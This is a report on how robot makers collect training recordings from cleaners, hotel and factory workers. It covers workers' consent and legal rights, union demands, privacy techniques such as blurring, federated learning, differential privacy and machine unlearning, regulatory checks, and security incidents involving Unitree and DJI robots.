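Shift began cleaning New York flats for free on 28 May 2026 and makes its money from recordings of the work. Its cleaners wear head cameras on visits that last about two hours, according to Cleanfax's *AI Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning for Data*. Shift is an offshoot of the German company Microagi, which anonymises the data it collects, sells them to AI laboratories and keeps some for its own research (Semafor's *AI startup offers free home cleaning to train robots* (2026)).

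Harry Kilberg, who runs Shift in the United States, told Semafor that the company wants to "democratize the AI economy" by letting someone clean a neighbour's flat for free and still earn money from the recording. Shift says it pays tens of thousands of people in 15 countries to record their activities, according to TechYes' *Ai training data startup shift free cleaning* (2026). Shift does not appear to have published what a New York cleaner earns, so it is hard to tell whether cleaners who record their work earn more than an ordinary cleaning wage.

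| Who makes the recordings | What they get | Who holds the data | What refusing could cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel staff in Seoul | Wages, with no reported extra | RLWRLD | Their employer's goodwill |
| 1X's remote operators | Pay that 1X does not publish | 1X | The job, since recording is part of it |
| Staff of Chinese centres | Wages | Probably the centre's operator | The job, for the same reason |
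| Gao Bo, at home | 20 yuan an hour | Whoever pays her, and any buyers | The income |
| Factory workers in Guangdong and Karur | Wages, with no reported extra | Data companies and their customers | Possibly the job |
| Shift's cleaners | Pay that Shift does not publish | Shift, Microagi and AI laboratories | Probably the booking |

### Consent when refusing may cost the job

Nobody told Kirubakaran what the camera was for, so she could not have consented. In Europe, telling her would not have been enough, because regulators rarely accept that an employee's consent is freely given.

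A European company that hires someone specifically to demonstrate tasks can rely on her contract to justify recording her, because the job requires it. A packer's employer can't use that justification, since she can pack without a camera. The employer would have to show that recording her is necessary for a legitimate interest, which is difficult when it could pay volunteers to demonstrate the same task. RLWRLD needs only about ten people at the Lotte Hotel, so a hotel in Munich could probably find enough volunteers. Their consent might be valid if colleagues who declined kept the same shifts, pay and prospects.

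Chinese law lets employers use personal data without consent to manage staff, but this exception probably does not cover selling film of an assembly line to a robot company. If it doesn't, the Guangdong factories would need consent from each worker who can be identified from the footage.

TechYes reports that Shift's cleaners "may decline any specific task they are not comfortable performing", but this applies to the cleaning, not the recording. According to Shift's own website, as copied in fragmede's *Get your chores done for free as training data in NYC*, cleaners record their work "in exchange" for the company covering their cost. A cleaner who refused to record would presumably lose the booking.

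Shift also plans to operate in Munich, where the EU's Platform Work Directive might apply if Shift's app organises the work using automated monitoring or decision-making. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive does not give workers a share of the money made from recordings, but it bars platforms from using automated systems to process workers' private conversations, so a cleaner's chat with a colleague should not end up in the data.

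### What an employment contract already covers

Many contracts give the employer everything an employee creates at work. Even without such a clause, American and British employers normally own the copyright in works that employees make as part of their jobs. A self-employed cleaner, however, may own any copyright in the video she films until she signs it over in writing.

EU trade secrets law does not let an employer stop people from using experience and skills they honestly acquired at work. Under that rule, Park could fold napkins the same way at another hotel. But he cannot stop Lotte from using a recording of how he folds them. An employer can therefore own the recording, which is all a robot maker needs, without owning the skill.

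It is less clear whether an employer can order a worker to record demonstrations for training robots. Many jobs normally include showing a new colleague how to fold a napkin, but arguably not wearing three cameras so that another company can build a product. A general clause about "work results" would be weak evidence that an employee had agreed to this, and it doesn't replace the legal basis that the GDPR requires.

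Employers can sell records of their employees' work even after the business fails. Google offered $10 million for the bankrupt Spirit Airlines' emails, chat messages, spreadsheets and operating records, according to ETNews' *숙련공의 머릿속에서 'AI 데이터 보물' 캔다* (2026). Those are office records, but a bankrupt warehouse operator could have years of recordings of workers demonstrating tasks for robots to sell.

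### Whether a worker has a claim on the trained model

Performers' rights let actors, musicians and dancers control recordings of their performances. The main international treaties define performers as people who perform literary or artistic works or folklore, and British law covers drama, music, recitation and variety acts. A waiter folding a napkin is very unlikely to qualify as a performer.

Copyright does not help much either, because it does not protect methods. In *Bikram's Yoga College v. Evolation Yoga* (2015), a federal appeals court in California held that copyright did not protect a sequence of 26 yoga poses and two breathing exercises, because the sequence was a system for improving health. The same reasoning would probably apply to a way of folding a towel, which is at least as practical. Even if a cleaner owned the copyright in her video, she would have to show that training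 on it infringed her rights and that she had not already licensed that use.

Data protection law gives a European worker the most rights over a recording of her, but only while she can be identified from it. She can ask for a copy, object to some uses and, in some cases, have the recording deleted. If the company relies on her consent or a contract to use the data, she can also get back the data she provided and give it to another company. In theory she could offer the same footage to a second buyer, although a copyright clause might stop her.

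None of these rights entitles her to a share of the model's revenue. To get compensation under the GDPR, she would have to prove that a violation harmed her, and a court might not count a missed licence fee as harm. A company can also anonymise first-person video fairly easily by removing faces, voices and account names, because the footage mostly shows hands. Anonymising it protects her privacy but ends most of the rights she could have used to bargain.

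### What unions have demanded so far

No collective agreement on robot training data appears to be public. Unions have bargained mainly over whether factories adopt robots and what happens to jobs when they do.

The largest dispute was at Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics and plans to put Atlas humanoids into its Georgia plant from 2028. In January 2026, the company's Korean union wrote that "not a single robot using new technology" would enter the workplace without an agreement (Reuters, *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan*, 2026). In June, 92% of the union's 39,668 members backed a strike. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) presents the July walkout as a strike against Atlas, but the union also wanted higher pay, a bigger bonus and later retirement (Stan, *Hyundai robot strike*, 2026).

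The strikes reduced Hyundai's production by about 55,200 vehicles, according to industry estimates in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Hyundai agreed to share information about new technology, hold talks with the union on employment when it starts new businesses, and add 500 technical jobs, but the union did not get a veto. Members approved the deal with 61.55% of the vote (Choi, *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*, 2026). Neither the reported demands nor the deal covers training data.

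Korean unions may have more room to bargain over recordings of workers' movements than over the introduction of robots. The lawyer Kim Sang-yu explains in *AI 도입, 노조와 어디까지 교섭해야 하나* (2026) that, under labour ministry guidance from September, employers need not negotiate the decision to introduce AI or robots, but may have to negotiate once a resulting change in working conditions is foreseeable. Asking staff to work with cameras strapped to their hands changes their working conditions immediately.

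Video games are a closer precedent, since studios record performers' movements to animate characters. Members of SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, went on strike for nearly a year, partly because the union said the studios' AI proposals left out some movement performers. The contract they ratified in July 2025 requires consent and disclosure before a company makes an AI replica of a performer. Hotel workers could also ask for consent and disclosure, but they would need a broader rule, because a robot can copy the way Park folds without looking like him.

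### Pay, royalties, a veto or a ban

A one-off payment is simple, and the worker keeps it even if the robot never works. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that learning from this kind of data at scale is "very unproven". A share of future profits could therefore be worth nothing. JD.com presents its programme as extra income for local people, and Gao likes being paid for chores she used to do for free. But hourly rates tend to follow local wages rather than the value of the data, and few workers know what the buyer pays.

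Royalties would let workers benefit if the robots succeed. Employers in Germany who claim an employee's patentable invention must already pay the employee reasonable compensation, so there is precedent for paying workers for a contribution on top of their wages. Makers can object that nobody knows which recording improved the model, but they could avoid that problem by dividing a fund according to hours recorded.

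If a maker trained a model on 10 million recorded hours and paid $10 million a year into such a fund, each hour would earn $1 a year. Someone who had recorded six hours a day for 300 days would receive $1,800 a year, compared with the $5,400 she had earned at Gao's rate. A waiter who had recorded for twelve hours would get $12 a year. Royalties would therefore matter mainly to full-time demonstrators, unless the fund paid more for rare skills.

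Some unions, such as the United Auto Workers, instead want their members to share in employers' productivity gains from robots, while carmakers answer that they need those gains to stay competitive (Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* (2026)). Profit sharing is easier to calculate than royalties but would leave out Gao and Shift's cleaners, who do not work for the companies that will use the robots.

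A veto over recording would give workers more bargaining power than a veto over robots, since it applies before the robot maker has the data. German works councils come close to having one, because head cameras and wrist sensors can monitor staff. They could insist on volunteers and limit resale of the recordings, but they generally cannot set pay that unions normally negotiate. Employers can answer that a veto in one factory only sends the data company to another. ITIF's *KCTU's Digital Policy Push Risks Protecting Yesterday's Jobs* (2026) argues more broadly against giving Korea's union federation a regular role in AI policy, on the grounds that it could harm future workers. The employers' point is strong for towel folding, which millions of people can demonstrate, but weak for rare skills. South Korea's government is spending $33 million to record the know-how of "master technicians",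 who would be hard to replace if they refused.

Workers could also ask for a ban on using their recordings to replace them. Ravi Shankar, who runs Objectways, told NPR that his Indian clients want robots for work they cannot find people to do, such as tapping rubber trees or dusting remote solar panels. If so, a ban that covered only jobs people already hold should have little effect on those clients. Carmakers would resist it more, since they want robots on production lines where people now work.

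A ban protects few people if it covers only those in the recordings. Footage from Karur could train a robot that replaces packers in Ohio, and a buyer that never signed the agreement would not have to follow it. An employer could more realistically promise that, for a fixed number of years, it will not dismiss the employees it records in order to replace them with robots trained on their work. That promise would not help the packers in Ohio, but Kirubakaran could hold her own employer to it.

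## Limiting what is kept and removing it from trained models

A robot maker can respect the rights that owners, guests and workers have over recordings only if it designs its robots and training systems to do so. Article 25 of the GDPR requires such data protection by design. CMS lists measures that suit robots, such as processing images on board, overwriting them quickly and lowering the cameras' resolution. Researchers tested several such measures in 2025 and 2026, mostly in simulation. The measures work fairly well on data that have not yet left the robot, but removing a recording's influence from a trained model is much harder.

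### Processing on the robot

A robot can interpret its camera images on board, send the maker only the result and discard the images, which leaves reviewers and labelling companies no footage to watch. It can also recognise its wake word locally instead of streaming sound to the cloud. But the maker loses training data and has to put a more powerful computer in each robot.

The results alone can still reveal a lot about a home. Xu and Ayday (2026), in *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, tested three kinds of floor map in 120 simulated indoor scenes: one with true distances, one with rescaled coordinates and one that recorded only which places connect. The simulated robot reached its goal every time with all three. An attacker with a collection of maps could match a slightly altered copy to the right scene 97% of the time when the maps used true distances, but only 53% when they used rescaled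 coordinates.

The map of connections was easier to match than the rescaled map, although it contained less measured detail. In a second set of simulated houses, the rescaled map was easier to match. Less detail does not always mean more privacy, so a maker has to test each format. The attacker in this test matched altered copies of the same map, and linking maps from two separate visits would probably be harder.

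Some changes improve privacy with almost no loss of performance. When the robot had to find an object, Xu and Ayday replaced the object's name with a region on the map. The attacker's score for guessing the type of object fell from 1.00 to 0.08, and the robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Simplifying the shapes of obstacles was a worse tradeoff. It lowered the attacker's score from 0.70 to 0.56 but also cut the score for predicting collisions from 1.00 to 0.95.

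A maker might instead process encrypted data in the cloud without decrypting them. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, found that this could make a model up to ten million times slower, so a calculation that normally takes a hundredth of a second would take more than a day.

### Short buffers

A ring buffer holds the most recent images in temporary memory and continually overwrites the oldest. At thirty images a second, a thirty-second buffer contains 900 images from each camera. The robot saves them only if an event such as a collision or a dropped glass triggers a recording.

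Overwriting footage soon after it is recorded should not affect how the robot moves, because its control software mainly needs the latest images. But it deprives engineers and injured people of footage that could show what went wrong. If someone notices a scratched floor in the evening, the robot has already overwritten the footage that would explain it.

A buffer also gives little protection if its trigger is too sensitive. A robot that saves five thirty-second clips from two hours of filming keeps about 2% of the images, but one that mistakes ordinary pauses for failures and saves fifty clips keeps about 21%. Makers do not appear to have published how often their triggers misfire in homes.

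### Lower resolution

A camera that captures only 16 by 12 pixels never records a sharp image that could leak. It reduces a face to about two pixels by two, according to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026).

*Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB* (Huang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) combines ultra-low-resolution colour images with full-resolution depth data. The model labels each part of a scene as a sofa, table or other object, and its score measures how well those labels overlap with the correct ones.

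| What the model received | Score on the dataset used for training | Score on an unfamiliar dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Full colour and depth | 71.2 | 50.6 |
| Tiny colour image and full depth | 72.2 | 41.2 |
| Depth alone | 68.4 | 37.7 |
| Tiny colour image alone | 40.6 | 17.7 |

The low-resolution system matched a leading model that used full colour on familiar data but fell well behind on unfamiliar data, which matters for a robot that has to work in a home its maker has never seen. Most of its ability came from the depth data, which can still reveal a person's outline. The researchers also had a real robot find objects such as a sofa, but did not test fine work such as folding clothes or reading a medicine label.

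People want a robot's camera to use lower resolution as it gets closer to faces and documents, although the robot needs the most detail at close range. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that asked 149 people at what resolution images from a moving robot stopped containing private information. When the robot was more than three metres from a face or document, the most common answer was 32 by 32 pixels. At about a metre it was 16 by 16, and at less than half a metre many people chose 8 by 8.

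Those limits could suit a robot crossing a room, but a robot sorting post has the letters right in front of it. A maker could use low-resolution cameras for moving around and a sharp camera that sees only the area around the robot's hands. The robot's owners would probably prefer this to blurring. In a separate survey of 62 people by the same researchers, most preferred low-resolution capture to processing a sharp image afterwards.

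### Blurring people

Blurring faces in training videos seems to do little harm to a robot's performance. *HABIT* (2026) describes a set of demonstrations in which robots work around people. The researchers trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on the original videos and separately on copies with blurred faces. They ran 20 trials of each of six tasks, including serving food and packing boxes. With blurred training data, the robot did equally well on two tasks and had one more successful trial on each of the other four. Twenty trials per task are too few to reveal small differences, but a maker that says it needs faces to train such a robot would have to explain this result.

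The model relied on posture, arm movements and the surroundings, all of which face blurring leaves visible. But *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of privacy for smart glasses, notes that software can recognise someone by clothing, body shape, posture or gait without seeing a face. A family friend could also use these cues to tell apart the members of a three-person household.

Some newer systems replace the whole person with an artificial one. *StablePrivacy* (2026) does this for video, but its output keeps the type and colour of the clothing and the original sequence of poses, which preserves some of the person's gait. A maker can't easily remove all the movement, because a robot learning to hand someone a plate has to see how people reach for it.

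Blurring software also misses people. The system in *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) had an average success ratio of 0.97 at hiding what it was supposed to hide, or 0.94 under more complicated rules. If 3% of images failed, a three-minute clip of 5,400 images would contain about 160 failures, and one clear image can be enough to identify a guest. 1X, which promises to blur people in its operators' view, does not appear to have published an error rate.

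Huang, Daniel and colleagues point out that a robot that blurs images after capture still holds the sharp originals in its memory for a short time. If it saves the originals anywhere, the blurred copies are not anonymous under the GDPR.

### Selective logs

A maker can further reduce what it stores by logging joint positions and error codes all the time but video only around a fault. This makes some faults harder to reproduce, especially those that depended on what was in the camera's view. The protection fails if engineers switch on full logging to investigate a problem and forget to switch it off.

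The GDPR limits how long a maker may store personal data, but the AI Act's logging duties and the new EU rules on product liability give the maker reasons to keep records. CMS recommends a separate retention period for each type of data. For example, a maker might keep error codes for a year, blurred clips for a month and raw video for thirty seconds.

Customers who share video for one purpose may also want to stop others from training models on it. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) describes faint changes to robot demonstrations that make them nearly useless for training. A small robot model trained on the altered videos succeeded in 7% of attempts across ten simulated tasks. It failed completely at eight of them but succeeded in 62% of attempts at another. A warehouse could try altering its video this way before sending it to an outside company, but that would not help against the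 robot's own maker, whose software handles the images first.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, each robot or site trains a copy of the model on its own recordings, which stay where the robot made them. It sends a central server only the changes to the model. The server combines the changes, usually by averaging them, and sends back the improved model.

*An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning* (Duan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared federated fine-tuning with ordinary training on pooled recordings, using both simulated and real robot arms. *FedVLA* (2025) and *RoboFL* (2026) made similar comparisons in simulation.

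| Test | Success with federated training | Success with pooled recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, 40 simulated tasks | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Duan and colleagues, real arms at two sites | 55.0% | 70.8% |
| Duan and colleagues, real arms at three sites | 43.3% | 67.8% |
| *FedVLA*, four simulated household tasks | 63.3% | 65.0% |
| *RoboFL*, eight simulated tasks with little data | 41.3% | 52.8% |

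Federated learning nearly matched pooled training in two of the simulations but did much worse on real arms. Duan and colleagues think this was mainly because the sites had calibrated their arms differently, although all were the same model. The robot usually reached the right cube but could not grip or stack it precisely. A maker that calibrates every robot in its own factory might lose less performance.

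Home internet connections are another constraint. The best model in that study exchanged 7.24 gigabytes in each training round, or more than 700 gigabytes in each direction over a hundred rounds. Training only a small add-on to the model cut this to about 24 gigabytes and achieved the same success rate in simulation. Weaker models lost accuracy with the add-on.

Federated learning can also expose private data, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training samples from the model updates that participants send (*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, 2026). And because the recordings stay in the home, the maker's staff cannot watch them to label failures.

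### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. *PrivORL* (2025) gives the standard definition. If *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ in one record, and *M* is the training method, then for every set of possible results *O*:

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, including someone's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. The training software achieves this by capping each example's influence and adding random noise. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) calls differential privacy the de facto standard for reducing leaks from training data and notes that Google used it for a language model, VaultGemma.

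For robot data, the strength of the privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record, such as a single moment or a whole trajectory. A household may contribute hundreds of trajectories. With ε = 1 for each trajectory, the guarantee for a household that contributed ten would weaken from a factor of 2.7 to about 22,000, which offers almost no protection. A maker should therefore treat everything from one home as a single record, which requires more noise.

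The noise does the most damage when there are few examples. In tests on synthetic data, *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) found that with ε = 1 and 100 examples, 87–100% of training runs produced a worse model than the one they started from. With 1,000 examples, most methods did far better. The noise might be tolerable for a company with recordings from a million tasks, but probably not for one adapting a robot to a single warehouse.

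A maker could also protect only the sensitive parts of each image. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) tested this on image generators with a privacy budget of ε = 0.5. Standard differential privacy produced pictures of bedrooms with badly distorted colours, while a version that treated blurred copies of the training images as public produced sharp pictures. However, the test used three million training images, and the models generated pictures rather than robot movements. No robot maker appears to have released a vision-language-action model trained with differential privacy.

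### Testing whether a recording trained a model

A membership inference test tries to determine from a trained model's behaviour whether a particular recording was in its training data. Peng, Li and colleagues describe their May 2026 paper, *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, as the first systematic study of such tests on this type of model.

The researchers used four simulated benchmarks from a collection called LIBERO. In each, they trained models on half the trajectories and held back the other half. For each test sample, they gave the model the image and instruction from one moment of a trajectory and compared the movement it generated with the recorded one. A close match suggested the model had trained on that sample.

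On OpenVLA, an openly available model, this comparison achieved an average AUC of 0.92. AUC is the probability that a random training sample scores higher than a random sample held out of training, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out samples, the test found about 70% of the training samples.

Those rates can mislead when few of the candidates come from the training set. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 samples, and the maker trained on 100 of them. The test finds about 70 of the 100 but also flags 99 of the other 9,900, so only 41% of the samples it flags were used in training. At a stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would find about 58 training samples and wrongly flag about ten others.

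Whole trajectories are much easier to recognise than single moments, because the evidence from each moment adds up. Peng and colleagues compared movements over whole trajectories and separated training trajectories from held-back ones almost perfectly on OpenVLA. However, they tested only 100 held-back trajectories per benchmark. Even with no false alarms among 100, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, an auditor who tested 9,900 trajectories that were not used in training would wrongly flag about 300.

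The study was also limited to simulated tasks and to small training sets of 190 to 226 trajectories, each used many times in training. Larger datasets and fewer repetitions usually make it harder to tell whether a particular recording was used, so a model trained on recordings from thousands of homes may reveal less. The result is more relevant to a maker that adapts a model to one hospital or warehouse.

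The person running the test must also already have the recording, so a stranger could not use the test to extract video of someone's kitchen from the model. The test could still confirm a suspicion, for instance that a leaked clip from a clinic came from the maker's training data. It could also help a warehouse that kept its own copies of recordings check whether the maker had trained on them without permission.

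Peng and colleagues tried five defences. Adding noise to the robot's movements or rounding them made the test less accurate but sharply reduced the robot's success, because the robot needs the same precision that reveals the training data. Distorting the camera images had a similar effect. Choosing movements with some randomness kept the robot's success rate at 72–74% but lowered the test's AUC only to 0.85.

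Switching off random parts of the model while it ran was the best compromise. This cut the AUC to 0.72 with a success rate of 67%, compared with a success rate of roughly 70% without this defence. All five defences work while the robot is running, so anyone with a copy of the model could turn them off. Stopping training early did not help much either, because the AUC had already reached 0.80 after only 1,000 training steps, when the robot was still less capable.

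A model can also reveal a person's habits without revealing a recording. If a robot learns how its owner likes dinner, anyone who runs the adapted model can learn those preferences by watching the robot cook. Christie and colleagues tie the personal behaviour to a key, such as a password, so that without the key the robot reverts to its general behaviour. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security and privacy, describes a surgical model whose internal data could be used to identify individual surgeons by their style.

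### What erasure can mean after training

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent and the robot's maker has no other legal basis for processing the data, or when the maker used it unlawfully. The maker must then delete the recording and normally has to tell anyone it shared the data with, such as a labelling company.

The right to erasure applies to a trained model only if the model itself contains personal data. Under Opinion 28/2024, models are not automatically anonymous, and the GDPR still applies to a model if someone can extract personal data from it. A model that outputs only movements is less likely to reproduce a face than one that generates video, such as the world model 1X announced in January. European courts do not appear to have ruled on either kind.

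Under California's privacy law, an AI system can contain personal information if it can output that information. Chinese law requires a company that finds deletion technically difficult to stop using the data except to store and secure them. Neither law specifies how a company should apply these rules to a robot model trained on data from thousands of people.

The simplest response is to delete the source recording and leave the current model unchanged. The maker's next model will then not learn from the recording if the maker trains it from scratch or from a version that predates the recording. If the maker only updates the existing model, the recording's influence may carry over indefinitely.

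Retraining without the recording is the most reliable way to remove its influence. This is practical for a small adaptation. Peng and colleagues' training runs on OpenVLA took 17 to 28 hours on four high-end processors, so a maker could collect a month's erasure requests and retrain once. Repeating OpenVLA's original training would take much more computing, because the model learned from about 970,000 demonstrations. A maker can reduce the amount of retraining by training separate models on separate groups of recordings, so that each request affects only one model, but it has to set this up before training begins.

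Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead of retraining it. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) tested this on OpenVLA and another robot model. The method makes the model worse at predicting the actions it should forget while penalising changes to everything else. It adjusts selected parts of the model that handle vision, language and movement, because changing only one of these left more of the unwanted behaviour intact.

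A cruder method, which only pushed OpenVLA away from the unwanted actions, left it succeeding at 40% of its tasks. VLA-Forget removed those actions about as thoroughly and left the model succeeding at 78%. But the model's accuracy on actions it was supposed to retain still fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Owners would be unhappy if a neighbour's erasure request made their robot noticeably clumsier.

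Makers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely so that it can run on a robot's computer, and this can also undo some of the forgetting. After strong compression, VLA-Forget's forgetting score fell from 93 to 88, and the cruder method's fell from 93 to 80. Ranjan and Polyzou warn that repeated requests could gradually degrade the model, and that their method does not provide certified erasure.

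Their tests concerned unwanted behaviours rather than one person's recordings, and none of their six measures was a membership test. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise removes a recurring fault in a robot's behaviour. A guest who asks for erasure instead wants a model that behaves as though it had never been trained on her recordings. Such a model would still fold the sheet in her video reasonably well, since it learned from many other sheets. If it failed badly on that one video, the failure would suggest that the maker had once trained the model on it.

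### What a regulator could verify

European data protection authorities can demand access to a company's data and equipment. They could check some of the company's claims about a robot directly, but could only infer whether others are true.

| Maker's claim | Possible check | What remains uncertain after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video stays on the robot | Measure what the robot sends over several working days | Whether a later software update changes this |
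| The robot blurs people before storage | Show it artificial faces and count the misses | Whether gait or clothing still identifies people |
| The maker has deleted a recording | Search its servers, backups and contractors' systems for a planted clip | Whether copies exist elsewhere |
| A new model did not use the recording | Compare the list of training files with the deletion records | Whether the list is complete, and whether an older model passed on what it had learned |
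| Unlearning removed the recording's influence | Compare the model with one retrained without it | Whether a better test would find a difference |

*Fostering Robots* (Pablo-Martí and Mir Fernández, 2025) proposes the check with artificial faces and number plates. If a robot blurred all of 300 varied faces, its true error rate in similar conditions would probably be below 1%. But a robot that passes with 300 standing figures might still miss the face of a child under a table.

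Inspectors should also try to identify people after blurring. *Generative Video Anonymization* (2026) does this with separate tests for faces, gait, overall appearance and people who have changed clothes. The tests try to match each person across different moments in the video, so that the recognition software cannot just match the pose and background. *MIRAGE* also recommends training the software on the protected footage, because software trained only on ordinary video can make the protection look better than it is.

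A membership test gives useful but inconclusive evidence of whether a deleted recording still influences a trained model. A high score would justify an investigation, but a low score could mean that the maker erased the recording's influence, that it never used the recording, or that the test was not good enough to detect it. An order to delete a whole model, like the one the FTC obtained against Ring, is easier to check than an order to remove the influence of one person's data.

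The most useful evidence would come from records the maker creates before anyone complains. If the maker keeps a list of the recordings used to train each version of its model, an inspector can see which versions were trained on a deleted clip and when the maker replaced them. The list should use file numbers and digital fingerprints rather than names or images, so that it doesn't become another record of who was in the room.

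## Access by hackers, foreign governments and police

Hackers and foreign intelligence services can copy a robot's recordings without asking anyone, whereas an inspector has to ask the robot's maker for its records. Police can often get recordings from the maker without the owner's agreement.

### What a Unitree G1 sends to China

The G1 is a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) describes taking one apart, copying its software and recording its internet traffic. Within five seconds of starting up, the robot connected to two servers that he located in China. Every five minutes it sent a status report of about 4.6 kilobytes, with its battery readings, joint positions, temperatures, tilt and running programs. He found no privacy policy, consent request or way to opt out, and nothing on the robot showed that it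 was sending data.

The G1 also has a depth camera, two microphones, a laser scanner and satellite positioning. Mayoral-Vilches found their data circulating inside the robot, along with software that can stream video to the cloud. In his summary, he writes that the robot transmits sound and images to outside servers. In *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter account of the same work, however, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) list sound, video and mapping only as possible surveillance channels and say that their limited inspection of the traffic "didn't allow us to confirm this". The messages they describe reading contained no sound or images.

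The published figures for the amount of data also disagree with each other.

| Figure | In ten minutes | In a day at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Status reports of 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds | 9 kilobytes | 1.3 megabytes |
| Data counted going to the main server | 187 kilobytes | 27 megabytes |
| Stated speed to the main server, 1.03 megabits per second | 77 megabytes | 11 gigabytes |

At the stated speed of 1.03 megabits per second, the robot would have sent about 400 times as much data as Mayoral-Vilches counted. He may have measured the speed of short bursts, since a status report takes only about a thirtieth of a second to send at that speed. But he describes the flow as sustained, which is inconsistent with his count.

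The count, 187 kilobytes, is about twenty times what two status reports need. Connection set-up, repeated packets or other messages might account for the rest, but neither paper breaks it down. The total is far too small for continuous video, since it would hold only a second or two, but it could hold about a minute and a half of compressed speech. The counts also leave out the robot's voice chat, which uses a separate connection. The study therefore shows that the G1 sent data about its own condition without notifying its owner, but leaves open whether it sent anyone's conversations.

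Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a security company that develops the kind of AI defence he recommends, so it benefits from alarming results. The legal criticism is still partly sound. Even battery readings can show when someone is at home using the robot, so a European owner would generally be entitled to be told about the data collection. The lack of consent matters mainly under the ePrivacy Directive's rule on taking data off a device.

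Makris and Finisterre separately found a flaw that let someone within Bluetooth range take full control of the G1 and several other Unitree models. At the end of September 2025, Unitree posted on LinkedIn that it had fixed most of the security problems users had found and would release the updates soon. The company does not appear to have answered the claims about status reports in detail, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurements and published the results.

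### The DJI Romo breach

An attacker using Bluetooth has to be near the robot, but a flaw in the manufacturer's server can expose the whole fleet. In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal accidentally discovered that he could access the cameras and maps of about 7,000 DJI Romo robot vacuums belonging to other people, according to FindLaw. *Robot Vacuums Have A Big Problem With Privacy* (Corbett, 2026) reports that he had a PlayStation controller and help from an AI coding assistant, and that he could also get sound and live video. Azdoufal told The Verge what he had found, and DJI fixed the flaw in February.

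DJI's system evidently accepted Azdoufal as a customer without checking which robots were his. Encrypting the video on its way to the server would not have helped, because the server gave him access. Processing images on the robot would have left fewer recordings to steal, but he could still have watched the room through a live camera feed.

Other robot vacuums besides the Romo have had security failures. In 2024, hackers took over several Ecovacs vacuums in American homes and shouted insults through their speakers. Consumer Reports tests robot vacuums for security, has found flaws in some, and reports them to the makers. Corbett also describes a 2020 study in which researchers in Singapore and Maryland used a vacuum's laser sensor to recover sound from vibrations. It was a laboratory demonstration, but it means that leaving out the microphone does not completely rule out eavesdropping.

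A humanoid with the same flaw would expose more than a robot vacuum does, because it sees more of each room and can open doors. As far as public reports show, no one has hacked a fleet of home humanoids, but very few homes have one.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act will require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for connected products, including robots. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, a maker must assess the security risks of each product, ship it without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and protect it against unauthorised access. The maker must normally provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if shorter. Owners must be able to delete their data from the robot easily.

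These duties apply to every robot supplied from that date, even if the model is older. Robots supplied earlier are exempt unless they are later substantially modified, so most home robots sold in 2026 and 2027 will never have to meet the full standard.

A duty to report exploited flaws has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers older robots too. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, and it must inform affected users. The law defines an exploited flaw as one that a malicious person has used, so a maker might not have to report a flaw like the Romo's if a well-meaning engineer finds it before an attacker uses it.

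Makers of ordinary robots will probably be able to assess their own compliance, but some more sensitive products, such as home security cameras, face stricter checks. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The law also limits a product to the data it needs for its intended purpose. This could help prevent unnecessary status reports, though a maker can argue that it needs battery readings to keep its robots running.

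Since August 2025, the EU's rules for radio equipment have required basic protection of personal data in most new internet-connected wireless products. These rules apply until the main duties begin. A UK law in force since April 2024 bans easily guessed default passwords on consumer devices. It also requires makers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and say how long they will provide security updates. Neither set of rules would necessarily have caught a permissions error on DJI's server.

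### Sending recordings to another country

A robot maker can itself send recordings abroad, however good its security is. Under the GDPR, a company may transfer personal data outside the European Economic Area only with specific protection. The European Commission can declare that the destination country protects data adequately, or the sender and recipient can sign standard contract terms and check whether local law allows the recipient to follow them.

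In May 2025, Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company let staff in China view European users' data without showing that the data had essentially the same protection there. TikTok appealed. By the authority's reasoning, a robot maker transfers data to China whenever an operator there views video from a robot in Lyon, even if the video stays on a server in Frankfurt.

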